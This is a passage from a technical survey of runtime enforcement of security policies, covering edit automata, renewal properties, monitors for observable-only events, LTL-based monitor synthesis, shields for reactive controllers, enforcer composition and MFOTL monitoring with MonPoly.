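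Ligatti and colleagues state as a theorem that, for finite traces, this method enforces every property that a computer can check and that allows the empty trace. The theorem needs no special notion of equivalence, because the monitor outputs every allowed trace unchanged. If every run ends, the buffer only has to be empty at the end of an allowed run. But a server that never stops might obey its policy and still leave events in the buffer forever.

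### Infinite renewal properties

The 2005 paper settles what happens on infinite traces. It calls P an *infinite renewal property* if, for every infinite trace σ,

σ satisfies P ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ satisfy P.

An allowed infinite trace may violate the property many times along the way, but it must always return to an allowed prefix. Ligatti and colleagues prove that some edit automaton effectively enforces P, with equality as the notion of equivalence, if P is an infinite renewal property, the empty trace satisfies P, and a computer can decide P for every finite trace. The automaton is the buffering monitor, and there are three cases to check:

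1. If the attempted trace is finite, the output is its longest allowed prefix. For an allowed trace, that is the whole trace.
2. If the trace is infinite and allowed, it has infinitely many allowed prefixes. The monitor empties the buffer at each of them, so every event eventually comes out.
3. If the trace is infinite and violates P, it has only finitely many allowed prefixes. After the last of them the monitor outputs nothing more, so the output is a finite allowed trace.

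Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, because all prefixes of an allowed trace are allowed, while a violating trace has no allowed prefixes after its first bad one. The class also contains liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this rule by withholding all actions until the audit occurs, so a program that never performs one has no visible effect. Some renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness. In one example from the paper, a user may repeatedly obtain credentials and then log in, but may never log in as the system's administrator. A trace that ends after the user obtains credentials can still become allowed if it continues, but one in which the user has logged in as administrator cannot.

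Buffering fails for the common requirement that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With a single resource, this is a renewal property because the trace is allowed again after each close. With two resources, however, a program can open both, then close and reopen each in turn forever. It eventually closes everything it opens, but at least one resource is always open after the start. No non-empty prefix is allowed, so the monitor would never output anything. Buffering also fails for the requirement that a program must terminate. Every finite prefix of a non-terminating run is allowed, so the monitor would output the entire infinite run, which violates the policy.

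When equivalence means equality, the properties that edit automata can effectively enforce are almost exactly the renewal properties. Ligatti and colleagues identify one exception, which they call a corner case, where the monitor can work out the only allowed way for the run to continue. Suppose a policy permits a program either to do nothing or to send *ping* for ever. The infinite trace of pings has only one allowed finite prefix, the empty one, so this is not a renewal property. But once the program attempts its first ping, only one allowed trace is left, so the monitor can ignore the program from then on and output pings endlessly. If the program would have kept sending pings, the output equals its trace, and if not, the output is still allowed. The exact condition for enforceability therefore requires each allowed infinite trace either to have infinitely many allowed prefixes, or to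 have a prefix after which it is the only allowed continuation and the monitor can compute its events. Ligatti and colleagues judge that the corner case adds little to what edit automata can do.

### What happens to a trace that breaks the rules

The edit automaton drawn for the market example in the 2003 report departs from the buffering recipe. It holds back a take that comes before payment. If the matching payment comes next, it outputs both; otherwise it discards the take and outputs a warning. If the customer pays first, it lets browsing through at once, then outputs the take and the payment together when the customer takes the apples.

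Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, report that they tried, as an exercise, to use the theorem to show that this automaton enforces the market policy, and failed. They then wrote down what the English description of the policy seems to require and compared it with the outputs of the drawn automaton and of the one that the theorem constructs:

| Attempted trace | Output the description suggests | Drawn automaton | Automaton from the theorem |
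|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
| pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse | browse, pay(2), take(2), browse | browse, warn | nothing |

On the first trace, which obeys the policy, the outputs differ only in the order of paying and taking, which the policy treats as equivalent. The other two traces break the policy, and all three columns differ. In the second row, the customer makes one mistake and then correctly buys two apples. The drawn automaton allows this purchase, but the theorem's automaton blocks it along with everything else. The intended output in the third row is debatable because the description does not specify whether a customer may start a second purchase before finishing the first.

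This comparison is consistent with the theorem that some edit automaton effectively enforces the policy, since Bielova and Massacci conclude that both automata do. They object to the definition of enforcement, which places almost no limits on how a monitor treats violating traces. For these traces, they write, "the only available theoretical fix is amputation", meaning that the theorem's monitor cuts the trace back to its longest allowed prefix.

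One can defend the definition as a minimum that lets designers choose the response. A shop may want a warning after a mistake, while a bank may prefer to freeze the account. But then users can't tell from a proof that a monitor enforces a policy what the monitor will do when somebody breaks the rules. Designers can't always fix this by writing the response into the property, because the property applies only to the output. Once the monitor has removed the unpaid take, nothing in the output shows that a warning was due.

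The theorem's construction has a practical weakness as well. It presupposes a test that classifies every finite trace, and it stores the history of the run in the automaton's state, which requires infinitely many states. Bielova and Massacci offer an alternative for policies that a finite automaton can express. Some of the automaton's states are accepting, a finite trace is allowed if it ends in one of them, and an infinite trace is allowed if it visits them infinitely often. The monitor follows the automaton's transitions and keeps a queue:

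- If the next state is accepting, the monitor outputs the queue and the current event, and empties the queue.
- If the next state is not accepting, it adds the event to the queue.
- If the automaton has no transition for the event, it suppresses that event and all later ones.

Every policy of this form is a renewal property, so the monitor enforces it effectively. The monitor has finitely many states, but the queue can grow without limit while a transaction stays open.

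Programmers, however, tend to write monitors by hand. In 2005, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker presented Polymer, a system for writing and combining run-time policies for Java programs. Bielova and Massacci warn that a monitor written in Polymer may not match the construction used in the proof, so the programmer still has to show that it enforces the intended policy.

Monitors that edit a program's events can interfere with one another when combined, whereas Schneider's monitors combine safely because each can only stop the program. If one monitor reads the program's events and a second reads the first one's output, the second may insert events that the first would have forbidden. Bauer and colleagues noticed this in 2002 and observed that it cannot happen if the two monitors deal with separate sets of events.

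### Events that return a result

Buffering assumes that the program continues as if the withheld events had happened. This assumption can fail for the rule "whenever the program reads the file, it eventually closes it". The rule is a renewal property because the trace is allowed again after each close, so by the theorem, a monitor can enforce it by holding back every read until the program closes the file. But the monitor cannot return the file's contents while it withholds the read, and without them the program may never reach the close.

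Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their example is a monitor that would pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the program to receive a reply, check what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether the e-mail should have gone out. No reply can come to an e-mail that nobody sent. Time causes a similar problem, since an event may have a different effect if the monitor releases it later. Insertion has limits too, as a monitor can't insert an event that requires a secret key it does not have. The 2003 report had already recommended precise enforcement for interactive programs, which need an event to return a value before they continue. (An LLM agent, which usually reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next, is in the same position.)

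Basin, Jugé and colleagues make a related criticism in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They find it unclear how an edit automaton is supposed to interact with the system it controls, because the model has an input stream and an output stream but no channel for returning anything to the program.

Ligatti and Reddy introduced *mandatory results automata* in 2010. The program sends the monitor a request, and the monitor must return a result, but it may first perform its own operations on the underlying system. If the request is to send an e-mail, for example, the monitor can check the recipient, then either send the message and return a confirmation or refuse and return an error. Because the model separates the program's requests from the operations the system performs, it can describe a monitor that answers a request without executing it.

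To return the true contents of a file, the monitor must perform the read, and it cannot then remove the read from the output. If the policy requires the file to be closed and the program never closes it, the monitor can keep the trace allowed only if it can close the file itself. When programs need true results promptly, a monitor therefore cannot enforce many of the policies that buffering added to Schneider's class.

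### Events that a monitor can observe but not stop

All the models so far assume that a monitor can stop any event. Schneider had noted that it cannot stop the clock, and in 2012 Basin and colleagues developed a theory that accounts for such events. They divide events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and *only observable* ones, which happen regardless. Clock ticks are only observable. So are many administrative steps, such as giving a user a new role, when they happen in a part of the system that the monitor doesn't control.

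Like Schneider's, their monitor terminates the system if a controllable event would violate the policy. If the event is only observable, the monitor detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

The theory needs a more demanding notion of safety. Let O be the set of only observable events, and let U be the set of traces that can occur at all, including all their prefixes. A property P is safety relative to U and O if every trace in U that violates P has a finite prefix α such that:

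- α does not end with an event in O, and
- no continuation of α both belongs to U and satisfies P.

The first condition requires α to be empty or to end with an event that the monitor could have prevented, so that the monitor can intervene in time. The second condition describes a bad prefix within U. If O is empty and U contains every trace, the definition reduces to ordinary safety.

Basin and colleagues prove that, provided a computer can decide which finite traces belong to U, a monitor can enforce P exactly when three conditions hold:

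1. P is safety relative to U and O.
2. A computer can decide whether a given finite trace is a prefix of some trace in U that satisfies P.
3. The empty trace satisfies P.

These conditions are both necessary and sufficient for enforcement, whereas Schneider's were only necessary. The monitor permits an event as long as the run can still continue to an allowed trace. This would fail if an event that the monitor can observe but not stop removed the last such continuation. Condition 1 rules this out, because the violating trace would need an earlier prefix that already had no allowed continuation, and the monitor would not have let the run get that far.

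Two policies with time limits show the difference. Suppose time never stops, so every infinite trace in U contains infinitely many ticks. The first policy says that after a failed login attempt, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can enforce the policy by observing the failure, counting the ticks and preventing any login that comes too early.

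The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. The trace "request, tick, tick, tick" satisfies it, because the delivery may still come before the next tick. A fourth tick would violate the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick by terminating the system. Refusing the request would violate transparency, because the system might have delivered on time. The policy is an ordinary safety property, but it fails condition 1 because every violation becomes final at a tick. A monitor that could make the delivery itself would have another option, but these monitors can only terminate the system.

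Whether a policy is enforceable can therefore depend on how a single event is classified. In another of their examples, a system must undo all its steps in reverse order after a failure before it does anything new. A monitor that can prevent failures can enforce this policy, but one that can only observe them cannot, because a second failure could break the policy while the system is still undoing its steps.

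### Deciding whether a policy is enforceable

Someone who writes a policy would like to know in advance whether any monitor can enforce it. How hard that is to decide depends on the language of the policy, and Basin and colleagues give exact answers for four languages:

| Language of the policy | Difficulty of deciding enforceability |
|---|---|
| Pushdown automata (finite automata with a stack as extra memory) | undecidable |
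| Finite automata | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with time limits on its operators | EXPSPACE-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and EXPSPACE allows exponential growth. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, so the test may be slow for large policies, but a designer has to run it only once per policy, before the monitor starts.

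The policy of undoing all steps after a failure needs a pushdown automaton, because the automaton has to remember an unlimited number of steps and their order. No algorithm can decide whether policies expressed as pushdown automata are enforceable, even if the monitor can stop every event. For any pushdown automaton B, we can construct a policy that allows the empty trace, every infinite trace and every finite trace that B accepts. If B rejects some non-empty finite trace, the policy forbids that trace but allows all its infinite continuations, so it is not a safety property. The policy is thus enforceable exactly if B accepts every non-empty finite trace, and no algorithm can decide this for every B, which is a classical result.

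For the other three languages, the test comes with a method for building the monitor. The monitor tracks the set of states that an automaton for the policy could be in, much like Schneider's security automaton, and discards any state from which no allowed trace is reachable. It terminates the system if a controllable event would leave the set empty. If the policy contains time limits, events carry timestamps, and the monitor advances the states by the time elapsed since the previous event before processing the next one.

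### Partial control

Edit automata have full power over every event, while the monitors of Basin and colleagues can only terminate. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, combine the two approaches by sorting events into four types, according to whether the monitor can suppress them and whether it can insert them:

| Type of event | Can suppress | Can insert | Example |
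|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before the system handles a request |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an e-mail |
| Observable | no | no | a tick of the clock |

"Controllable" is narrower here than in the 2012 theory, where it means only that the monitor can prevent the event. In the e-mail example, Khoury and Hallé mean that the monitor can block the message. This is consistent with Ligatti and colleagues, who call sending an e-mail an event that a monitor cannot suppress, because they mean that the monitor cannot hide the suppression from a program that expects a reply.

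Buffering requires the monitor to both suppress and insert events, because it holds an event back and releases it later. Khoury and Hallé show that buffering works only if every event that arrives while the trace is not yet allowed is controllable. A monitor can therefore hold back a transaction of file opens and writes, but not one with an e-mail or a clock tick in the middle. In the corner case, the monitor needs a controllable or suppressible event at which to cut off the program, followed by an ending made up entirely of events it can insert. To prevent a violation by terminating the program, the monitor only needs to be able to suppress the event that would complete the violation. For instance, it can enforce the read-then-send policy if it can block every kind of send, whatever control it has over other events.

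The earlier results are special cases. If every event is suppressible, the enforceable properties are Schneider's safety properties. If every event is controllable, they are the renewal properties plus the corner case. If every event is only observable, the monitor can enforce only the property that allows all traces. Giving a monitor more control over an event never makes an enforceable property unenforceable.

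These results require the monitor to leave allowed traces unchanged. Khoury and Hallé also consider looser rules, including one that lets a monitor add events freely as long as the output keeps all of the program's own events. Such a monitor can enforce "never two *a* events in a row" by inserting some other event after each *a*, even if it cannot block or delay the program's actions. In general, a monitor with this restriction can enforce a property if that property contains a stricter one that is both a liveness and a renewal property, because the monitor can then always insert a finite repair.

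The opposite rule lets a monitor remove events freely but not add any. If it can suppress every event, it can always output nothing. Under this rule the empty output counts as transparent as well as sound, so every property that allows the empty trace becomes enforceable, although the program achieves nothing. Khoury and Hallé take this as evidence that transparency is too weak a requirement, which is close to Bielova and Massacci's complaint about violating traces. Khoury and Hallé propose that a practical suppression monitor should remove only the events that violate the policy from a violating trace. In the market example, the monitor would discard the unpaid apple and let the customer's next, correct purchase go through.

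## 2006 to 2020: building monitors and enforcers from temporal logic

Security automata and edit automata have to be designed by hand. Cassar objects that the writer of an edit automaton must choose where it suppresses or inserts events, and so must specify how to enforce a rule as well as the rule itself. From 2006 on, several research groups automated the design. The user writes a formula, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), and an algorithm builds the monitor from it. A proof that the algorithm is correct covers every monitor it builds, whereas each hand-written monitor needs its own proof.

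### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. While a file is still open, F close ("eventually close") is neither true nor false. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, dealt with this in 2006 by adding a third value. (This is Andreas Bauer; the Bauer who worked with Ligatti and Walker is Lujo Bauer.) The verdict on a prefix u is

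- *true* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula;
- *false* if no infinite continuation does, which makes u a bad prefix;
- *inconclusive* in all other cases.

No later event can change a verdict of true or false, and the monitor gives each as early as possible. Suppose a policy requires that the program never send after a read, and also that it eventually send after every read. The verdict becomes false at the first read, without waiting for a send, because no continuation can satisfy both requirements.

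Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a procedure that turns any LTL formula φ into a monitor for these verdicts:

1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. Do the same for ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, delete every state from which it accepts no infinite trace. The remaining automaton for φ can read a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the one for ¬φ can read it exactly when some continuation violates φ.
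3. Make both automata deterministic by tracking the set of states each could be in, as Schneider's security automaton does.
4. Run them side by side. The verdict is false once the set for φ is empty, true once the set for ¬φ is empty, and inconclusive until then.
5. Merge states that lead to the same verdicts on all continuations.

Steps 1 and 3 can each increase the size exponentially, so a long formula may produce a huge monitor. After step 5, the monitor is the smallest deterministic one that gives the same verdicts.

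For the read-then-send rule, written G(read → G ¬send), the procedure produces Schneider's two-state security automaton plus a third state, which the monitor enters when a send occurs after a read. The verdict is false in the third state and inconclusive in the other two.

For "every request is eventually answered", G(request → F answer), the procedure yields a one-state monitor whose verdict is always inconclusive, however long a request waits. The rule is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes and the verdict can never be false. It can never be true either, because another request may arrive and go unanswered forever.

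Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a formula monitorable if every prefix has some finite continuation that settles the verdict. All safety properties qualify, and so do some that combine safety and liveness, such as "never send, and eventually close the file", because a send at any point would settle the verdict. Kim and colleagues use the same word for a stronger guarantee, that the monitor eventually detects every violation. The file example does not meet this definition, because a program that never sends and never closes the file breaks the rule, but the monitor never reaches a verdict.

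A deadline makes the request rule easier to monitor. Both papers also treat a timed version of LTL, in which a formula can require an answer within ten seconds. The monitor needs clocks as well as states, and its verdict becomes false if ten seconds pass without an answer. The monitor can report this violation, but Basin and colleagues showed that terminating the program cannot prevent it.

### Four values instead of three

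The verdict "inconclusive" applies both to a program with no open requests and to one that has ignored a request for an hour. To separate such cases, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced a four-valued logic, RV-LTL, in 2007. It replaces "inconclusive" with *presumably true* if ending the trace now would satisfy the formula, and with *presumably false* otherwise.

Take a program that answers a user's requests on the screen and can also read the secret file and send messages. An answer on the screen does not count as a send. The verdicts on one short trace are:

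| Event | Read-then-send, three values | Read-then-send, four values | Requests, three values | Requests, four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | inconclusive | presumably true | inconclusive | presumably false |
| read | inconclusive | presumably true | inconclusive | presumably false |
| answer | inconclusive | presumably true | inconclusive | presumably true |
| send | false | false | inconclusive | presumably true |
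| request | false | false | inconclusive | presumably false |

The four-valued monitor for requests has two states, "nothing waiting" and "a request is waiting". Its verdict may help an administrator look into a request that has waited too long. The verdict is a poor trigger for termination, because a monitor that stopped the program at "presumably false" would stop it at the first request, before the program could answer.

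### When the trace is complete

In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied LTL on finite traces under the name LTLf. The formulas look the same, but G means "at every position up to the last" and F means "at some position up to the last". A completed trace either satisfies the formula or violates it, so no third value is needed. Some formulas change meaning considerably, such as G F answer, which requires infinitely many answers on infinite traces but only requires the last event to be an answer on finite ones.

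Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, the ordinary kind that accepts a finite trace if the trace ends in an accepting state. One way to build it is to label each state with the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Let R stand for the request rule, G(request → F answer):

| What the rest must satisfy | After a request | After an answer | After any other event | May the run end here? |
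|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R ∧ F answer | R | R | yes |
| R ∧ F answer | R ∧ F answer | R | R ∧ F answer | no |

The last column depends on whether the formula in each state holds when no events remain. An "always" holds because nothing is left to violate it, and an "eventually" fails. For read-then-send, the automaton starts with the rule itself, moves to G ¬send after a read, and moves to *false* if a send follows. The run may end in either of the first two states. As with the monitors for infinite traces, the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

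The automaton also gives verdicts during the run. A violation is permanent once the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, and satisfaction is permanent once it can no longer reach a non-accepting state. Otherwise the verdict is open. In the automaton for requests, each state can reach the other, so the verdict stays open until the run ends. In the example trace, the final request leaves the automaton in the state R ∧ F answer. If the run ends there, the trace violates the rule.

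A monitor that terminates the program at that point makes the violation final, so enforcing the request rule takes more than termination.

### Store, dump and halt

Leucker, in *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, lists partial verification, testing and debugging among the uses of monitors, and adds control with a question mark. To control a program, a monitor needs a reaction for each verdict. In 2011 Yliès Falcone, Laurent Mounier and colleagues described enforcement monitors that consist of a finite automaton and a memory for events. Each transition carries one of these operations:

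- *Store* puts the event into the memory and outputs nothing.
- *Dump* outputs everything in the memory, followed by the current event, and empties the memory.
- *Halt* blocks the current event and everything after it.

An algorithm can use the rule's automaton to choose the monitor's operations, much as in Bielova and Massacci's construction with a queue. It chooses dump if the next state is accepting, store if an accepting state is still reachable, and halt otherwise.

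For the read-then-send rule, the memory stays empty because the monitor outputs each event immediately until the first send after a read, when it halts. For the request rule, the monitor stores the request and the read in the example trace, then outputs them with the answer when the answer arrives. It outputs the send that follows immediately. It stores the last request and never outputs it, so the output obeys the rule.

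Falcone and colleagues determined which properties such monitors can enforce, using a classification by Edward Chang, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. Its basic classes start from a set W of finite traces and differ in how many prefixes of an infinite trace must belong to W:

| Class | An infinite trace is allowed if | Example | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes are in W | the program never sends after a read | yes |
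| Guarantee | at least one prefix is in W | the program eventually performs an audit | yes |
| Obligation | it meets a combination of safety and guarantee conditions | if the program ever reads the file, it performs an audit at some time | yes |
| Response | infinitely many prefixes are in W | every request is eventually answered | yes |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in W | from some point on, the program never sends | not in general |
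| Reactivity | it meets a combination of response and persistence conditions | if requests never cease, answers never cease | not in general |

The response class includes the three classes above it. It matches the infinite renewal properties of Ligatti and colleagues, where W is the set of allowed finite traces. In 2012 Falcone, Jean-Claude Fernandez and Mounier presented response properties as the general limit of what sound and transparent monitors can enforce.

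The persistence example shows why the limit does not depend on the choice of operations. Suppose a sound and transparent monitor could enforce "from some point on, the program never sends". The program sends once and then only works. If it kept working forever, its trace would be allowed, so the monitor must output the send after finitely many events. Once the monitor has done so, the program sends again and goes back to work. The monitor must eventually output this send too, for the same reason. Repeating this puts infinitely many sends into the output, which violates the rule.

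A rule in the response class may still be impractical to enforce. Falcone's monitors have the same problem with the results of actions that Ligatti and colleagues acknowledged for edit automata. While the monitor holds a request in memory, another service cannot answer it.

The memory can also grow without limit, like Bielova and Massacci's queue. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) avoids this by accepting only rules whose finite automaton has an accepting state on every cycle. These rules form the largest class of regular properties (those that a finite automaton can express) that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce. The request rule is outside this class because its automaton can stay in the waiting state for any number of events.

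The restriction suits programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and centrifuges. A controller repeats a short cycle of reading sensors, computing and sending commands, so a rule can describe what must happen in each cycle. The monitor suppresses wrong commands from a hacked controller and issues commands itself if the controller fails to. The guarantee assumes that the monitor runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB access, has a secure link to the controller, and cannot be reconfigured during operation. These conditions are a modern version of Anderson's demand for a tamper-proof mechanism. The guarantee also assumes that the sensor signals are genuine, because a monitor that receives false measurements can enforce the rule perfectly and still let a tank overflow.

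### Inputs that the program does not control

Cassar builds enforcers from a different logic, Hennessy–Milner logic with recursion, whose formulas describe what a system may do after each event. In its safety fragment, a typical requirement is "after a read, no send may happen". Cassar's algorithm produces an enforcer that suppresses each forbidden event. A formula with two statements about the same event could give the monitor two possible reactions, so the algorithm first rewrites the formula until each event has exactly one continuation. Cassar proves that the resulting enforcers are deterministic, sound and transparent.

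This method works for events the program produces. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) extends it to inputs, which come from outside. Suppose a server must not accept a second request on a channel before it has answered the first. The monitor cannot make a client withdraw a request, but it can block further input on the channel until the server has answered. If the server cannot continue without the second input, the monitor can supply a default value.

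The monitor cannot control the contents of incoming messages, so Aceto and colleagues exclude formulas that restrict the values of inputs. A formula may still restrict an output by comparing it with an earlier input. They prove that, with this exclusion, monitors can enforce every formula in the safety fragment by disabling events.

### Shields: correcting an output at once

Some systems, such as hardware controllers, cannot wait for a buffer to empty because they must read their inputs and produce an output in every clock tick. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, note that a monitor for such a system can neither halt it nor add or remove time steps. They instead propose a *shield*, which reads the controller's inputs and outputs and replaces a wrong output immediately.

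Their running example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Three rules apply:

1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. Both lights are red while an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

A shield that always showed red would obey all three but permanently stop traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning the shield may change an output only when a violation is otherwise unavoidable, and then as little as possible.

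They construct the shield by solving a game. In each step, the opponent chooses the inputs and the controller's output, then the shield chooses the output that reaches the lights. The shield loses if the lights ever break a rule or if it changes an output when it is not allowed to. An algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can ensure it never loses, whatever the opponent does. The shield is a winning strategy written as a circuit.

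A shield can change the controller's outputs but not its inputs. In some states no rule is broken yet, but the next input can force a violation. These states lie outside the winning region, so the shield must act when the controller is about to enter one.

Under a principle called *k-stabilization*, the shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most k steps after the controller makes an error, counting the step where the error occurs. A second error during this recovery puts the shield into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. The algorithm starts with k = 1 and raises k until the shield can win or k reaches a limit set by the user.

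Bloem and colleagues tested a controller with a planted bug: in rare cases it switched from green on the farm road directly to green on the highway, which breaks rule 3. With no emergency vehicle in sight, a shield with k = 1 has to respond as follows:

| Step | Controller's output | What the controller may have meant | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | farm road green | farm road green | farm road green |
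| 2 | highway green | farm road green, or both red | both red |
| 3 | highway green | highway green | highway green |

At step 2, rule 3 would also permit the shield to keep the farm road green, but red on both roads is the only choice that is safe whatever follows. The shield cannot determine which of these two outputs was intended, so it allows for both. If red on both roads was intended, then green on the highway at step 3 is correct, and the shield has to copy it. If the shield had kept the farm road green at step 2, copying the highway's green at step 3 would break rule 3.

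A monitor that can only terminate would have shut the lights down at step 2. A buffering monitor would have held back the output until later ones made it acceptable, but no later output can repair a trace in which the controller has skipped the red phase. The shield changes one output in one step, and the traffic continues.

The tool built the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, as a circuit with 5 memory cells and 41 gates. The time to build a shield can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton for the rules, but it does not depend on the controller, because the shield has to work with any controller. This is the main advantage over proving the controller correct, and it lets users protect a component bought from another company even if they don't have its source code.

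The method handles safety properties and requires rules that allow at least one output for every input. It also needs a fixed, finite set of possible outputs. Later shields for formulas with data relax this condition. How far a shield may depart from the original output is partly a matter of preference. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) lets the designer write a hard limit on deviation as a logical formula, and the algorithm then tries to minimise the total number of output signals the shield changes.

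### Enforcers that undo each other's work

A real policy usually has several rules, and building a separate enforcer for each is convenient. Schneider's monitors can be combined this way, but in 2016 Srinivas Pinisetty and Stavros Tripakis found that enforcers that buffer events cannot always be combined. In *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (2021), Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues further determined which combinations are safe. Their enforcers always output the longest prefix of the input that satisfies the rule, so they behave like Falcone's monitors with store and dump.

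A small example shows the failure. One rule requires the program to close a file after opening it, and another requires it to record every payment. The program attempts "open, pay, close", and the payment enforcer reads the output of the file enforcer:

1. The file enforcer stores the first two events and releases all three at the close.
2. The payment enforcer passes "open" at once, since no payment is waiting for a record. It then stores "pay" and "close".
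3. If the run ends here, the output is "open". The file stays open, and the combined system has broken the file rule.

Reversing the order does not help. If the payment enforcer comes first and the program attempts "pay, open, record", the final output is "pay", a payment without a record. A single enforcer built for both rules would output nothing in either case.

Designing the payment enforcer for input that always obeys the file rule does not fix this. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that its output would be exactly the same, although such knowledge can sometimes let an enforcer release events earlier. The run may end whenever the file enforcer has released its events, so the payment enforcer is not guaranteed any further input.

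Two enforcers in series do work if the first enforces a safety property, whatever regular property the second enforces. Every prefix of a safe trace is safe, so the second enforcer can cut the trace anywhere without violating the first property. The order matters. Suppose the file enforcer comes first, followed by one that allows at most one payment. If the program attempts "open, pay, pay, close", the file enforcer releases all four actions at the close, and the payment enforcer stops the output after "open, pay", leaving the file open.

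Enforcers can also run in parallel. Each reads the program's original events, and another component combines their outputs. If this component releases the longest prefix that both outputs share, the result is correct for two safety properties, but for "open, pay, close" it is "open" again. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a stricter rule works for all regular properties. Under this rule, the component releases the events so far only when both enforcers would release all of them. The payment enforcer would not release all of "open, pay, close", so the component releases nothing until the program records the payment.

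## 2008 to 2026: events that carry data, and checking traces with SMT solvers

Monitors built from LTL treat each event as a bare symbol such as *send*. Many rules also depend on the data inside the events, such as "send to x only if somebody has already approved x" or a limit on each customer's monthly withdrawals. From 2008 on, researchers extended temporal logic to such rules. Some of the resulting monitors keep the data in tables, as a database does. Others translate the trace and the rule into a formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, strings and other data can be made true.

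### Why finite automata run out of states

A monitor that observes only the symbols *approve* and *send* cannot distinguish the allowed trace "approve(A), send(A)" from the forbidden trace "approve(A), send(B)". If the list of names is fixed, a designer can give each combination of action and name its own symbol. A finite automaton can then express the rule, but it needs a separate state for every possible set of approved names. If two different sets shared a state, some name x would belong to only one of them, and the automaton would have to both allow and forbid send(x) from that state.

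With k names there are 2^k sets, so 10 names require 1,024 states and 20 names require more than a million. If the names can be arbitrary, like e-mail addresses, no finite automaton is large enough.

The approval rule is nevertheless easy to enforce. Schneider's security automata may have infinitely many states, and a programmer would store the approved names and look up each recipient. The monitor could also start a new two-state automaton whenever a name first appears. That works as long as the monitor can treat each name separately and only has to store one yes-or-no fact about it, but a monthly limit requires adding up amounts from different events. A general method needs a language that can refer to data and an algorithm that determines what to store.

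### Metric first-order temporal logic and MonPoly

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) is such a language. "First-order" means that events have arguments and that formulas can use "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). "Metric" means that temporal operators can carry time limits, so O[0,30) stands for "at some moment less than 30 days ago". The approval rule needs no time limit:

G ∀x (send(x) → O approve(x))

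Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, presented an algorithm that monitors a safety fragment of this logic. It became the basis of a tool that Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) describe in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*. MonPoly searches for violations, so for the approval rule it evaluates the negated formula send(x) ∧ ¬O approve(x). At each event it computes a table of values for every part of the formula, starting with the innermost parts, and keeps the tables it will need later:

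| Event | Approved so far | Recipient of this event | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. approve(A) | A | none | none |
| 2. send(A) | A | A | none |
| 3. send(B) | A | B | B |
| 4. approve(B) | A, B | none | none |

The output at event 3 includes the name B, so an administrator learns who received the message without approval.

Every table has to be finite. A table of all unapproved names would be infinite, but a table of the current message's unapproved recipients is finite. Basin and colleagues use the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days to show how easily someone writing a formula can overlook this restriction. If the manager is left as a free variable, the monitor would have to list every pair of a report and a manager who did not approve it, and that list would be infinite because the manager could be any value. The formula should instead state that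 there exists a manager who approves the report.

MonPoly can also compute sums, counts and averages. One policy in the tool paper limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days:

| Day | Withdrawal | User's total in the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alice, $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 20 | Bob, $300 | $300 |
| 20 | Dan, $300 | $300 |
| 20 | Charlie, $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 | Alice, $6,000 | $12,000 (violation) |
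| 60 | Charlie, $9,000 | $9,000 |

MFOTL works with sets, in which a repeated entry counts only once. Alice's two withdrawals have the same user and amount, so the formula has to include each event's position in the log to distinguish them. Without the position, the monitor would compute a total of $6,000 and miss the violation.

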